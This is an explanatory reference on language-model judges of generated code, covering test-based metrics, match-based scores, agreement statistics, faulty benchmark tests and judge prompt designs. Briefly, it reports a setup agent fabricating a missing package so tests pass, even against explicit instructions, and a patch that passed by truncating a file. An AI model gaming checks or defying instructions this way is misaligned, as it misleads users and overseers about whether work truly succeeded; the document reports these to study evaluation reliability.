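# Using language models to judge generated code without running it

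## What it means to judge code without running it

Large language models now write a great deal of software, and someone has to check whether it works. The usual way is to run the code on test inputs and compare the outputs with the expected ones. The alternative is to have a language model read the code without running it and return a verdict or a score. Researchers call this practice "LLM-as-a-judge", and the model is the judge. *From Code to Courtroom* (He, Shi and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 42 studies of such judges in software engineering. The earliest was from 2023, and 26 were from 2025, up to August. Generated code was the most common thing to judge, with 27 studies.

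Up to three things go into a judge. The candidate is the generated code in question. The description states in ordinary language what the code must do. A reference solution is other code for the same task, which people take to be correct. With $c$, $d$ and $r$ for the three, a judge is a function

$$J(c, d, r) \rightarrow y$$

in which $d$ or $r$ may be absent, though not both, and $y$ is either a verdict (1 for correct, 0 for wrong) or a score, often between 0 and 1. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *CODE-DITING*, define a wider function that also has an optional slot for test cases; a judge leaves that slot empty. The definition that He and colleagues give adds a choice between pointwise judging, which scores each candidate on its own, and pairwise judging, which picks the better of two. It also lets the judge return an explanation or suggestions for repair along with the verdict.

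The judge estimates functional correctness, meaning whether the code behaves as the description requires, and does not assess readability or style. Some systems called judges do execute code, so they fall outside the definition, but their results suggest how much accuracy a judge can lose by only reading. In an experiment by Findeis and colleagues, which He and colleagues summarise, a code-execution tool raised a judge's agreement with the true answers from below 42 percent to about 72 percent.

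### What running the tests measures

Suppose the task is to return the second-largest distinct value in a list of integers, or None if the list has no such value. A model offers this candidate:

```python
def second_largest(nums):
    return sorted(nums)[-2]
```

Four tests are enough to show how it behaves. On [4, 9, 1] and [2, 8] it returns 4 and 2, which is right. On [5, 5, 3] it returns 5, where the correct answer is 3. On [7] it crashes, because a list of one item has no second-to-last element. The candidate passes two tests of four, so its pass ratio is 0.5. In general, for a set $T$ of tests, each with an input $x$ and an expected output $o$,

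$$\text{pass ratio}(c) = \frac{1}{|T|} \sum_{(x,o) \in T} \mathbb{1}[c(x) = o]$$

where the bracket counts 1 if the output matches and 0 if it does not.

Most benchmarks are stricter and credit a candidate only if it passes every test. On that rule the example simply fails. The headline figure is then pass@1, the probability that a single candidate from the model passes all the tests of its task, averaged over the tasks. It is one case of a measure for $k$ tries. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, who introduced the HumanEval benchmark of 164 hand-written Python problems, estimate it by drawing $n$ candidates per task and counting the number $m$ that pass everything:

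$$\text{pass@}k = \mathbb{E}_{\text{tasks}}\left[1 - \frac{\binom{n-m}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}\right]$$

The fraction is the chance that $k$ candidates drawn at random from the $n$ include no correct one. For $k = 1$, the whole expression equals $m/n$, the share of correct candidates. Chen and colleagues drew 200 candidates per task. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) follows the less compute-intensive practice of turning off the randomness in the model's output and taking one candidate per problem.

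The two measures can differ widely. *CodeScore* (Dong, Ding and colleagues, 2023), which trained a model to predict pass ratios, labelled about 334,000 candidates for competition-style problems from the APPS benchmark. In the test portion of that data, the candidates, all from models of 2023 or earlier, passed 17.9 percent of their tests on average, but only 0.11 percent of them passed every test. A pass ratio therefore still separates bad candidates from less bad ones when almost all of them fail the strict rule. It can also overrate code. A function that always answers "no" is worthless, but it will pass half the tests of a yes-or-no task if the expected answers are evenly split.

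Either measure is only as reliable as the tests. With only the first two tests, the candidate above would have had a perfect pass ratio. *Benchmarks and Metrics for Evaluations of Code Generation* (Paul, Zhu and Bayley, 2024) notes that for benchmarks in general, the accuracy of a test-based verdict depends heavily on how adequate the tests are. HumanEval has an average of 7.7 tests per problem, and its successor HumanEval+ has about 764.

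### Why people avoid running code

Often there are no tests to run. Chen and colleagues noted in 2021 that a programmer who accepts an autocomplete suggestion has no tests for that line. Writing a thorough test suite takes skilled labour, and He and colleagues consider tests particularly hard to construct for some jobs, such as training an AI model or scraping websites. *MATCH* (Ghoummaid, Tchuiev and colleagues, 2025) adds niche languages such as Verilog and COBOL, where few people share tests and automatic tools may not exist.

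Even when tests are available, the code may not start. A program larger than a single function needs compatible versions of the right packages and the build tools its developers used, and the documentation often omits some of these. *HerAgent* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which 38 to 60 percent of Java builds failed in simulated or variant environments. AI agents have reduced this problem. *EnvPilot* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports an agent that set up 75 percent of 112 real projects in nine programming languages. *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (Matter, 2026) summarizes results on 100 Python repositories, where a system named SetupX reached 92 percent and Anthropic's Claude Code 73 percent.

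However, a passing test can be misleading when an agent built the environment it ran in. Matter constructed small projects that each needed a package the agent had no legitimate way to obtain. The agent in SetupX fabricated a replacement in all 16 runs when no rule prohibited it, so that the tests passed. It still did so in 15 of 24 runs when its instructions explicitly prohibited it. The tasks were impossible by design, so these results are weak evidence of how often the problem arises in ordinary projects.

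Judging code without running it saves time when the judge is small and the tests are slow, but it may not otherwise. On their APPS data, Dong and colleagues computed BLEU, a text-similarity score, in 26 seconds. Their trained judge took between 15 and 19 minutes, while running an average of 181 tests per task took about 20,700 times as long as BLEU, or roughly six days. But that judge is a small model that reads its input once and outputs a number. A reasoning model, which writes a long chain of thought before it answers, may produce pages of text about a ten-line function whose tests finish in a second. Yang and colleagues list heavy computation among the drawbacks of such judges. Small judges can also be inaccurate. *RM -RF* (2026) describes a light model that predicts, from source code alone, whether new unit tests will run and whether they will improve a test suite. Its average F1 score,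 a measure of classification accuracy on which 1 is perfect, was 0.69.

Running generated code is also risky, because it can delete files or, if someone has tampered with the model's training data, carry a virus. Chen and colleagues built a sandbox for HumanEval, an isolated environment with its own firewall rules, to keep programs from altering the host machine or sending data out of it. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) prints a test runner of about two dozen lines and warns in the same listing that a production system needs a hardened sandbox, resource limits, network isolation and a security review. Setting these up is familiar work that a team evaluating code every day will do once, whereas a lack of tests is harder to solve through engineering.

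### Resemblance to a reference solution

Before language models were good enough to act as judges, the common way to score code without running it was to use match-based metrics, which measure how closely the code resembles a reference solution. BLEU, which comes from machine translation, cuts both texts into runs of one to four tokens (words or symbols). For each length, it finds the share of the candidate's runs that also occur in the reference. It then averages the four shares and lowers the score if the candidate is too short. CodeBLEU combines BLEU with three other scores, usually weighting all four equally: a version of BLEU that gives some tokens more weight than others, a comparison of the two programs' syntax trees, and a comparison of how data flows through them.

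Dong and colleagues use bubble sort, a textbook sorting routine, to show how this goes wrong. They compare two programs against one reference solution. The first is an exact copy except that it has `=` in place of the comparison `>`. Python rejects this as a syntax error, so the program never starts. The second is a working rewrite that renames the function and its variables, swaps the two loop counters, and adds a flag that stops the routine early once the list is in order.

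| Program | Sorts the list? | BLEU | CodeBLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy with one wrong symbol | No, it does not compile | 0.961 | 0.884 |
| Rewrite with new names and an early stop | Yes | 0.204 | 0.265 |

This is almost inevitable because one wrong symbol changes at most ten of the few hundred short sequences, whereas renaming a variable changes every sequence that contains it.

The fault is general, although Dong and colleagues chose their example to illustrate it. When Chen and colleagues plotted the BLEU scores of correct and incorrect HumanEval solutions, the two distributions overlapped heavily, and incorrect programs often scored higher than correct ones. Using several references per task reduces the problem. *PROBE* (2026), a benchmark, takes the best CodeBLEU match over all the references it has and uses that score only as a complement to tests.

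The renamed rewrite would also fail many test suites, because they call the function by name and `bubbleSort` would no longer exist. In *Impossible Code, Barely Changed Score* (2026), a Qwen model answered each question of MBPP, a benchmark of short Python tasks, 128 times. The original prompts omit the function name that the tests expect, and at least one answer passed for only 12.45 percent of the questions. With the name in the prompt, the figure was 79.38 percent. A reader who knows what the code is for can disregard the function's name, which is part of the appeal of a judge.

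Embedding similarity is a softer kind of matching. CodeBERTScore, for example, uses a pre-trained model to turn each token of the candidate and the reference into a vector that reflects its context, then scores how close the vectors are. It tolerates changes of wording better than BLEU, but it still needs a reference and still measures similarity to it.

### Three input formats

A judge can work with a reference, without one, or with a reference and a description together. Dong and colleagues set out the three possibilities, and their trained model accepts all of them. For the second-largest task, the NL-only format (NL for natural language) consists of the description and the candidate:

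```
Description:
Return the second-largest distinct value in a list of integers,
or None if the list has no such value.

Candidate:
def second_largest(nums):
    return sorted(nums)[-2]
```

The Ref-only format has a reference solution in place of the description:

```
Reference solution:
def second_largest(nums):
    distinct = sorted(set(nums))
    return distinct[-2] if len(distinct) > 1 else None

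Candidate:
def second_largest(nums):
    return sorted(nums)[-2]
```

The Ref+NL format contains all three pieces:

```
Description:
Return the second-largest distinct value in a list of integers,
or None if the list has no such value.

Reference solution:
def second_largest(nums):
    distinct = sorted(set(nums))
    return distinct[-2] if len(distinct) > 1 else None

Candidate:
def second_largest(nums):
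    return sorted(nums)[-2]
```

In the NL-only format, the judge can see from the word "distinct" that duplicates matter. In the Ref-only format, it has to infer this from the call to `set`, and it also has to decide which features of the reference are requirements and which only reflect how one programmer wrote it.

Much of the literature speaks of "reference-free" evaluation, which means evaluation that works without a reference solution. The term describes a property of a method, not a fourth input format or a particular technique. NL-only is the input format that has this property, but other methods have it too. Running hand-written tests needs no reference solution, and neither does MATCH, a metric from Ghoummaid and colleagues that turns the description and the candidate into one vector each and measures the angle between them. MATCH takes the same input as an NL-only judge but processes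 it quite differently. An earlier version of the review by He and colleagues excluded embedding metrics such as CodeBERTScore from its definition of a judge, on the grounds that they only compare numerical representations and cannot assess a program independently or justify a score.

The property matters because anyone who has a reference solution and can run it can also make tests, by inventing inputs and recording the reference's outputs. Dong and colleagues made more than 100 tests per task this way. So the complaint that no tests exist is strongest when there is no reference either, and in that case NL-only is the only format left.

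In any format, the judge must infer what a test run would show. It must first identify the requirements, which for the small task are to return the second-largest distinct value, or None if there isn't one. It must then trace the code and see that `sorted` keeps duplicates and that the index -2 assumes at least two items. Finally, it must find inputs for which the code therefore fails, such as [5, 5, 3] and [7]. The candidate is correct on any list of two or more numbers without duplicates, so a judge that checks only typical inputs will approve it. *JURIST* (2026), which trains small reasoning models as judges, uses a similar process in its prompt, which tells the judge to go through the logic line by line and then work through a list of edge cases by reasoning alone.

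## How to check a judge against test results

To measure a judge's accuracy, researchers give it candidates they have already tested and compare its verdicts with the test results. *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (Crupi, Tufano and colleagues, 2025) does this with CoderEval, a benchmark of 230 Java and 230 Python problems. Each problem has a description, a reference solution and a test suite.

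The first step is to collect candidates, preferably from several generators. Models make different mistakes, so a judge's results on one generator may not carry over to another. Crupi and colleagues had eight models write code for the problems and added the human-written reference solutions, for 2,686 candidates in total. *ICE-Score* (Zhuo, 2023) used HumanEval solutions from a single OpenAI model, mostly 20 per problem, to test a prompt that has GPT-3.5 grade code from 0 to 4. The choice of candidates also determines how hard they are to judge. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (Dong, 2026, not the Dong of CodeScore) counted as wrong only candidates that passed the tests in the task and then failed a hidden set. Obvious failures never reached the judge, so the study's error rates apply to subtle bugs.

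Next, the researcher runs the tests and labels each candidate with either pass or fail, or with the fraction of tests it passed. The judge then reads the same candidates without seeing the results. The judge may sometimes fail to return a usable verdict. In the CoderEval study, DeepSeek Coder 6.7B, a small model from 2023, returned none for 22 percent of the Python candidates. A researcher who drops such cases should report how many there were, because they may be the hardest ones.

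The last step, comparing the judge's verdicts with the test results, needs a measure of uncertainty. Candidates for the same problem tend to fail together, so a sample contains less information than the same number of independent candidates would. Dong's audit study therefore computed its intervals by resampling whole problems. On 110 wrong candidates from 56 problems, it reported a detection rate of 30.0 percent, with a 95 percent interval from 20.0 to 40.7 percent.

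### Verdicts against labels

If both the verdict and the label are yes or no, four counts contain everything:

| | Passes the tests | Fails the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict "correct" | true positives (TP) | false positives (FP) |
| Verdict "wrong" | false negatives (FN) | true negatives (TN) |

The true positive rate is the share of correct candidates that the judge accepts, and the false positive rate is the share of wrong candidates that it accepts. Accuracy is the share of all $n$ candidates for which the judge's verdict matches the label.

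$$\text{TPR} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN} \qquad \text{FPR} = \frac{FP}{FP+TN} \qquad \text{accuracy} = \frac{TP+TN}{n}$$

Papers on bug detection often treat a detected bug as the positive instead, so their false positive rate is the share of correct candidates that the judge rejects, or one minus the TPR above.

Crupi and colleagues measured a TPR of 0.72 and an FPR of 0.50 for GPT-4-turbo, a model from 2023, on Java. At those rates, a judge given 100 correct and 100 wrong candidates accepts 72 of the correct ones and 50 of the wrong ones. It is right on the 72 correct ones it accepts and the 50 wrong ones it rejects, which is 122 of 200, an accuracy of 0.61.

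That sounds better than it is, since a coin would get 0.50. Cohen's kappa subtracts the agreement that chance alone would produce. With $p$ for the share of candidates that pass the tests and $q$ for the share that the judge accepts,

$$\kappa = \frac{\text{accuracy} - p_e}{1 - p_e}, \qquad p_e = pq + (1-p)(1-q)$$

Here $p$ is 0.5 and $q$ is 0.61, so $p_e$ is 0.5 and kappa is 0.11/0.5 = 0.22. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for a judge that gives every candidate the same verdict. The correction matters most when most candidates have the same label. If 90 percent of the candidates are wrong, a judge that rejects everything has an accuracy of 0.90 and a kappa of 0.

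Crupi and colleagues also report a bias coefficient, the average verdict minus the average label, which equals $q - p$. A positive value means the judge is too generous overall. A judge can have zero bias and still be inaccurate. As they point out, a judge that accepts five wrong candidates and rejects five correct ones has zero bias, even though all ten verdicts are wrong.

### Rank correlation and ties

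Many judges return a score, and a fair test of a score is whether it puts better candidates above worse ones. Kendall's tau looks at every pair of candidates. A pair is concordant if the score and the label order it the same way, discordant if they order it in opposite ways, and tied if the two candidates are equal on either. With $C$ and $D$ for the numbers of concordant and discordant pairs, $T_J$ for the pairs tied only on the judge's score, and $T_L$ for those tied only on the label, the usual version is tau-b:

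$$\tau_b = \frac{C - D}{\sqrt{(C+D+T_J)(C+D+T_L)}}$$

Spearman's rho replaces both sets of values by ranks, giving tied items the average of the ranks they share, and takes the ordinary (Pearson) correlation of the ranks:

$$\rho = \frac{\text{cov}(R_J, R_L)}{\sigma_{R_J}\,\sigma_{R_L}}$$

For yes-or-no verdicts and labels, ties are everywhere. The judge above sees 100 × 100 = 10,000 pairs of one correct and one wrong candidate. It orders 72 × 50 = 3,600 of them properly and 28 × 50 = 1,400 the wrong way round, and it gives the same verdict to both members of the other 5,000. Here $C$ is $TP \cdot TN$ and $D$ is $FP \cdot FN$. With $n_{\text{correct}}$ and $n_{\text{wrong}}$ for the numbers of correct and wrong candidates, and $n_{\text{accepted}}$ and $n_{\text{rejected}}$ for the numbers that the judge accepts and rejects, tau-b becomes

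$$\tau_b = \rho = r = \frac{C - D}{\sqrt{n_{\text{correct}}\; n_{\text{wrong}}\; n_{\text{accepted}}\; n_{\text{rejected}}}}$$

Spearman's rho and Pearson's $r$ reduce to the same expression, because ranking a list of zeros and ones only rescales and shifts it. In the example, its value is 2,200/9,755, or about 0.23. All three coefficients are therefore equal for a yes-or-no judge, and reporting more than one adds no information.

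The three coefficients differ again when the judge returns a finer score, and ties in the labels then favour coarse scores. If half the candidates are correct, a metric that ranks every correct candidate above every wrong one, and never gives two candidates the same score, has a tau-b of only about 0.71 and a rho of about 0.87. It loses marks because it also orders pairs that the labels leave tied. A yes-or-no judge with no errors gets 1 on both. This effect can decide which method scores higher. On the Python problems, Zhuo reports a tau of 0.279 for ICE-Score, which has five grades, and 0.276 for METEOR, a text-matching metric with a continuous scale. By Spearman's rho, METEOR is ahead, at 0.327 to 0.282.

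Zhuo used the implementation in SciPy, a standard Python library, whose default is tau-b. The formula that Dong and colleagues print in the CodeScore paper is different:

$$\frac{C - D}{C + D}$$

This leaves out ties altogether, which makes it a different statistic, Goodman and Kruskal's gamma. For the judge above, gamma is 2,200/5,000 = 0.44, almost double its tau-b. Gamma can also greatly overstate how well a judge agrees with the tests. A judge that accepts all 200 candidates except a single incorrect one has no discordant pairs, so its gamma is a perfect 1, while its tau-b is 0.07.

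The published CodeScore results probably do not come from the printed formula, which ignores ties. One baseline, exact matching, scores a candidate 1 if it is identical to a reference solution and 0 otherwise. An identical copy should pass every test, since the expected outputs come from running the reference, so exact matching should never rank a worse candidate above a better one. The printed formula would therefore give a gamma of 1 or very near it, but the paper reports 0.0079. The software presumably counted ties, and a reader who wants to compare coefficients across papers has to check whether each one did.

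### The same judge on a different mix

If the example judge instead receives 100 correct and 900 wrong candidates, then at the same acceptance rates it accepts 72 of the correct ones and 450 of the wrong ones.

| Statistic | 100 correct, 100 wrong | 100 correct, 900 wrong |
|---|---|---|
| True positive rate | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| False positive rate | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Accuracy | 0.61 | 0.52 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.22 | 0.08 |
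| Tau-b, Spearman, Pearson | 0.23 | 0.13 |
| Gamma | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Share of accepted candidates that are correct | 0.59 | 0.14 |

The correlation falls by more than 40 percent, although the judge treats each kind of candidate just as before. The general relation, with $p$ and $q$ as above, is

$$r = (\text{TPR} - \text{FPR})\,\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{q(1-q)}}$$

When nearly all candidates fail, $p(1-p)$ is close to zero and pulls the correlation down with it.

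Coefficients from datasets with different pass rates are therefore not comparable, and pass rates in this literature vary widely. In the test portions of the three datasets that Dong and colleagues built, 0.11 percent of candidates passed every test for APPS, 7.6 percent for MBPP and 15.9 percent for HumanEval. The example judge's correlation with such strict labels would be about 0.01, 0.12 and 0.16. Dong and colleagues correlated their scores with pass ratios, which vary more than strict labels do, so their own figures may be less affected.

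The remedy is to report the true and false positive rates together with the pass rate, so that readers can calculate every other number in the table. The two rates can also be used to correct a pass rate estimated with the judge, which here would be 52 percent instead of 10 without the correction. However, the rates depend on the dataset as well as the judge. A dataset with a low pass rate is often harder, with longer programs and subtler bugs, which will change the rates.

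### Per-problem and pooled correlation

There are two ways to compute a correlation when each problem has several candidates. The per-problem (or example-level) method computes a coefficient for each problem and averages them. The pooled (or corpus-level) method computes one coefficient across all candidates from all problems.

A judge can get a high pooled coefficient just by recognizing which problems are hard. Suppose 18 of 20 candidates pass on an easy problem and 2 of 20 on a hard one. A judge that looks only at the description, and accepts every candidate for the easy problem and none for the hard one, has a pooled correlation of 0.80, even though it cannot distinguish between candidates for the same problem. The per-problem method exposes this. However, if all the candidates for a problem pass or all fail, there is nothing to rank and the coefficient is undefined, so the average covers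 only problems the generator solves some of the time.

Calculating tau per problem or pooling all problems can lead to different conclusions. Averaged over four programming languages, ICE-Score's per-problem tau was 0.336 without a reference solution and 0.330 with one, so the reference didn't seem to help. The pooled tau was 0.313 without a reference and 0.409 with one. The per-problem figure is relevant for picking the best of several candidates, and the pooled figure for applying one cut-off score to all problems.

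### When the test labels are wrong

All of these statistics treat the test label as the truth. Crupi and colleagues checked the tests in CoderEval and excluded problems where they were unreliable. They first ran each reference solution on its own tests, and it failed in 20 Java and 39 Python problems. They then tried functions with a signature and an empty body, which passed the tests of 9 more Java problems. Finally, they tried functions that only return a fixed value such as `null`, `0` or `None`, which passed in another 17 Java problems and one Python problem. Excluding these 86 problems, nearly a fifth of the benchmark, left 184 in Java and 190 in Python.

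These checks take little effort, but they catch only the most glaring faults. A test suite that rejects an empty function may still accept a subtly wrong one, or reject a correct one that differs from the reference. Either error makes a judge's correct verdict look wrong. Suppose that tests pass 10 percent of wrong candidates and fail 5 percent of correct ones. With 100 correct and 900 wrong candidates, 185 pass, of which only 95 are correct. A judge that makes no mistakes would reject the other 90, so its true positive rate measured against the tests would be 0.51. With 100 correct and 100 wrong candidates, it would be 0.90.

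Audits from 2025 and 2026 suggest that error rates of this size are realistic, at least for tasks larger than a single function. The evidence for weak tests is strongest in competitive programming, where the requirements are exact. In *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors*, Xie, Xie and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write difficult tests for 106 problems from the Japanese contest site AtCoder, and ran them on 20,375 submissions that the official tests had accepted. They counted a failure only if the problem statement allowed the input and independently written accepted solutions supported the expected output. One agent's tests exposed 589 buggy submissions, 2.9 percent of the total, and five agents together found 906. Without the check on inputs, they would also have counted 1,094 submissions that failed only on inputs the problem rules out. *CodeHacker* (2026) found about 6,000 submissions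 in another contest dataset, CodeContests+, for which the original tests contradicted the known label.

In most current benchmarks, the task is to write a change to a repository, called a patch, and the tests are worse. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks from real Python projects, and its hidden tests come from the change that originally fixed each issue. SWE-bench Pro has 731 similar public tasks in several languages. *UTBoost* (2025) identified 26 tasks in Verified with insufficient tests. *TestJack* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 4,487 patches by leading models of 2026 that had passed the tests of five benchmarks.

 

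An agent wrote tests for requirements in the task that a patch might violate. A test counted only if the reference solution passed it, the patch failed it, and a second agent agreed that the task required that behaviour. By this standard, 34.4 percent of the passing patches were wrong. The share was 7.6 percent on Verified and 29.2 percent on Pro. One patch was supposed to produce a smaller compressed file. The original test compared only file sizes, so the patch passed by cutting bytes off the end until the file was shorter than the original, which left a file that no program could decompress.

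Estimates for the same benchmark can differ a good deal. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) describes another project, SWE-ABS, whose strengthened tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 passing patches on Verified (20 percent). The patches came from different systems, and the SWE-ABS tests draw on the reference solution, so some may require its incidental details. The SWE-ABS developers had already found such tests in 53 of the 500 tasks and revised or removed them.

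Tests can also be too strict and fail correct code. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that at least six engineers reviewed each of 138 Verified tasks that the company's o3 model did not solve consistently. They found serious faults in 59.4 percent of the tasks. In 35.5 percent of the tasks, the tests enforced implementation details, and in 18.8 percent they checked for functions not mentioned in the description. One test suite imports a function called `get_annotation`, but that name appears nowhere in the task, so a correct solution that uses another name fails. Since the engineers reviewed only tasks that a strong model had trouble with, the rate for the whole benchmark must be lower, but it is at least 16 percent.

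OpenAI then recommended SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated pipeline with human supervision judged 27.4 percent of the Pro tasks broken, while human reviewers judged 34.1 percent broken. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) flagged 200 of the 731 tasks in a separate audit and kept 642 after repairs. *SciCode-Verified* (2026) lists similar problems in scientific coding tasks: wrong expected answers, numerical tolerances that are too tight, and descriptions that contradict themselves.

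Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, used two language models to look for overly strict tests, and flagged 23 percent of tasks in Verified and 35 percent in Pro. One flagged task asks for a date-entry widget to stop crashing on very large numbers, but the test requires it to return exactly the string "0-0-0", which the description never mentions. To check the flags on Verified, they had a model loosen the tests and then reran 2,186 failed patches. The 61 percent that now passed is an upper limit on the share that were correct but rejected, because a looser test also lets wrong code through. When they forced the model to loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, 29 percent of the failed patches passed, and most of the newly passing patches they inspected did miss a related case.

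### Disagreements in which the judge is right

Some of a judge's apparent errors are therefore errors in the labels. Even after their exclusions, Crupi and colleagues found a few CoderEval candidates that passed the tests but that the judge had rightly rejected. *Pramana* (2026) reports that one panel of model reviewers had false-alarm rates about 40 percentage points apart on reference solutions from MBPP and HumanEval. This seems to be partly because some MBPP solutions contain real bugs that their tests miss. The samples were small (60 and 40 solutions), and the prompt may also have suited one benchmark better than the other.

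Not every disagreement should be excused this way. Dong's audit study used HumanEval+ and MBPP+, a similarly extended version of MBPP, and followed up 20 correct candidates that the judge had rejected. Running the reference solution on the inputs that the judge had flagged supported the judge's objection in 2 cases and contradicted it in 9. In the other 9 cases, the objection included no valid input to try.

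The same study also found many cases in which neither the judge nor the tests were clearly wrong. Of 110 candidates that failed the hidden tests, 57 went undetected in every reading by models from three families. Two model raters agreed that for 44 of those 57, the description did not settle which output the tests expected. An NL-only judge cannot know the expected output in such cases. The share is uncertain because the raters assessed the descriptions after the results were in, and one rater was the agent that had run the experiments. Crupi and colleagues read a sample of wrong acceptances by hand and attributed 27 percent of them to ambiguous descriptions.

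Researchers should therefore read a sample of the disagreements and settle each from the description. They should also read some cases in which the judge and tests agree. Correcting labels only where the judge disagreed can raise its score but never lower it, because errors that the judge shares with the tests stay hidden. Researchers can also check the tests before running any judge. *CodeAssay* (2026) uses mutation analysis, which makes many small changes to each reference solution and counts how many of the altered versions the tests reject. Its audit found 7 tasks with a reference solution that failed or contradicted its own tests.

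### Ratings from people

Some papers instead check judges against human ratings, which don't measure the same thing as tests. Zhuo used ratings for CoNaLa, a collection of short Python tasks, in which experienced developers graded how useful code from five models would be. The scale runs from 0, for code that is irrelevant and unhelpful, to 4, for code that solves the problem accurately, and each piece of code had 4.5 graders on average. A nearly correct line that a programmer can quickly fix may deserve a 3, even though it fails every test.

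The reference solutions averaged only 3.4 out of 4. Either some of them are wrong or the graders marked down correct code for other reasons, and the ratings alone do not show which.

Match-based metrics also agree better with human ratings of usefulness than with test results. BLEU's per-problem tau was 0.439 against the CoNaLa ratings and 0.251 against test labels on the Python version of HumanEval. Resemblance to a reference may well be a better guide to usefulness than to correctness, but the tasks and candidates also differ, and a yes-or-no label limits the tau that a continuous score can reach. Dong and colleagues had ten doctoral students rate, from 0 to 5, how reasonable various scores were for 100 HumanEval candidates, and the students gave the true pass ratio 4.6. This supports using the pass ratio as a standard, but the students rated the scores rather than the code, so the study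 provides no new labels for the code.

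## How to prompt a model to judge code

Prompts for judges differ mainly in how much the model writes before it commits to a verdict. Tong and Zhang (2024), in *CODEJUDGE*, compare several designs on a small task from HumanEval. The function `anti_shuffle` must sort the letters within each word of a sentence and leave the words and spaces where they are. Slightly shortened, the reference solution is:

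```python
def anti_shuffle(s):
    return ' '.join([''.join(sorted(w)) for w in s.split(' ')])
```

The four candidates are a version without the inner `''.join`, a function whose body is only `pass`, a copy of the reference solution with a variable renamed, and a correct rewrite that collects each word in a loop. Only the last two pass the tests.

### Asking for a verdict or a grade

The simplest prompt contains the description and the candidate, and optionally a reference solution. It asks whether the code is correct and allows only "Yes" or "No" as an answer. An ordinary model must then give its verdict in the first word it writes, before it can trace the code. For the `anti_shuffle` version without the inner join, it has to notice one missing call without that trace. Tong and Zhang use this prompt as their baseline but do not show its answers for the four candidates.

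ICE-Score, Zhuo's prompt from 2023, asks for a grade from 0 to 4. It opens with a general instruction that reads like a form for human raters and asks the model to keep the document open while reviewing. The criteria that follow define 0 as code that fails all possible tests and 4 as code that passes all of them, but they leave 1, 2 and 3 undefined. Zhuo's separate criteria for usefulness describe all five grades. The criteria also include instructions to go through the logic line by line and not to treat length as a sign of correctness. The prompt ends with three evaluation steps: identify what the problem requires, compare the code with it, and assign the grade. In the standard version, the model answers with only the grade, so it doesn't write these steps out.

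The table shows the grades for the four candidates, along with BLEU and the two CodeJudge designs described below. CodeJudge's results were the same with and without the reference solution.

| Candidate | Passes the tests? | BLEU | ICE-Score, Ref+NL | ICE-Score, NL-only | CodeJudge verdict | CodeJudge score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inner join missing | No | 0.779 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Only `pass` | No | 0.010 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
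| Variable renamed | Yes | 0.858 | 4 | 3.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Rewritten as a loop | Yes | 0.231 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 |

With the reference solution, ICE-Score gives the broken one-liner the same grade as the correct loop. Without the reference, it gives the broken one-liner the same grade as the empty function. This shows what can happen when a model has to pick a number without reasoning first, though one example proves little, especially one that a rival method's designers selected.

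### CodeJudge's two designs

CodeJudge makes the model write out its analysis. One of the paper's designs uses two calls. In the first, the model receives the description, the candidate code and, if there is one, a reference solution. The prompt tells it to list the required functions, check the code's logic against them and reach a conclusion, without providing a corrected version. The second call receives only this analysis and turns it into "Yes" or "No". For the broken `anti_shuffle`, the model notes in the first call that the code does not join the sorted letters back into words, and the second call returns "No".

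The second call can only extract the verdict from the analysis. Tong and Zhang describe it as a double-check, but its prompt contains neither the description nor the code, so it can't check much. Extracting the verdict is still useful because free text is awkward to score. When Crupi and colleagues collected verdicts from eight models, the answers came in so many forms that two of the researchers checked every one by hand. A script that extracts a score also needs a rule for when there is none. Zhuo's script records a 0, so a badly formatted answer gets the same score as worthless code.

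CodeJudge's other design makes a single call and returns a score. The prompt includes a list of common errors with a severity for each, and the model reports the errors it finds. Each one then costs a fixed number of points:

| Severity | Errors | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Negligible | Missing import, no message for unexpected input, inefficient code | 0 |
| Small | Edge case not handled | 5 |
| Major | Logic error | 50 |
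| Fatal | Undefined function or variable, unfinished code | 100 |

With $S$, $M$ and $F$ for the numbers of small, major and fatal errors, the score is

$$\text{score} = 1 - \min\left(1,\ \frac{5S + 50M + 100F}{100}\right)$$

The formula printed in the paper has a sign error, which would give a program with one logic error a score of 1.5. With the intended formula, the version without the inner join scores 0.5 because it has one logic error, the empty function scores 0 because it is unfinished, and the two correct programs score 1.

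A score of 0.5 roughly reflects how much repair the code needs, not the share of tests it passes. The broken `anti_shuffle` can be repaired with one function call, but its pass ratio is 0. Python's `join` accepts only strings, so the program crashes on every input, even an empty one. Tong and Zhang therefore use the error list for CoNaLa, where people rated usefulness, and the two model calls wherever the labels are pass or fail.

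The score also depends heavily on how the model classifies an error. The candidate at the start of this reference, which was meant to find the second-largest value, fails on lists with duplicates and on lists with fewer than two items. If the model classifies both faults as unhandled edge cases, the candidate scores 0.90. If it classifies the fault with duplicates as a logic error, the candidate scores 0.45. Tong and Zhang chose the three penalties because they gave the best correlation on 32 HumanEval tasks, which is a small sample for deciding how much worse one kind of error is than another.

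### What the longer prompts gained

Tong and Zhang tested the designs on HumanEval-X, which contains the HumanEval problems in several programming languages. The judge was GPT-3.5-Turbo-1106, a 2023 model. Averaged over five languages, CodeJudge's two calls were the most accurate in both formats and ICE-Score was the least. In the Ref+NL format, CodeJudge's accuracy was 80.56 percent, the bare question's 75.96 percent and ICE-Score's 70.91 percent. In the NL-only format, the figures were 73.13, 65.15 and 62.47 percent.

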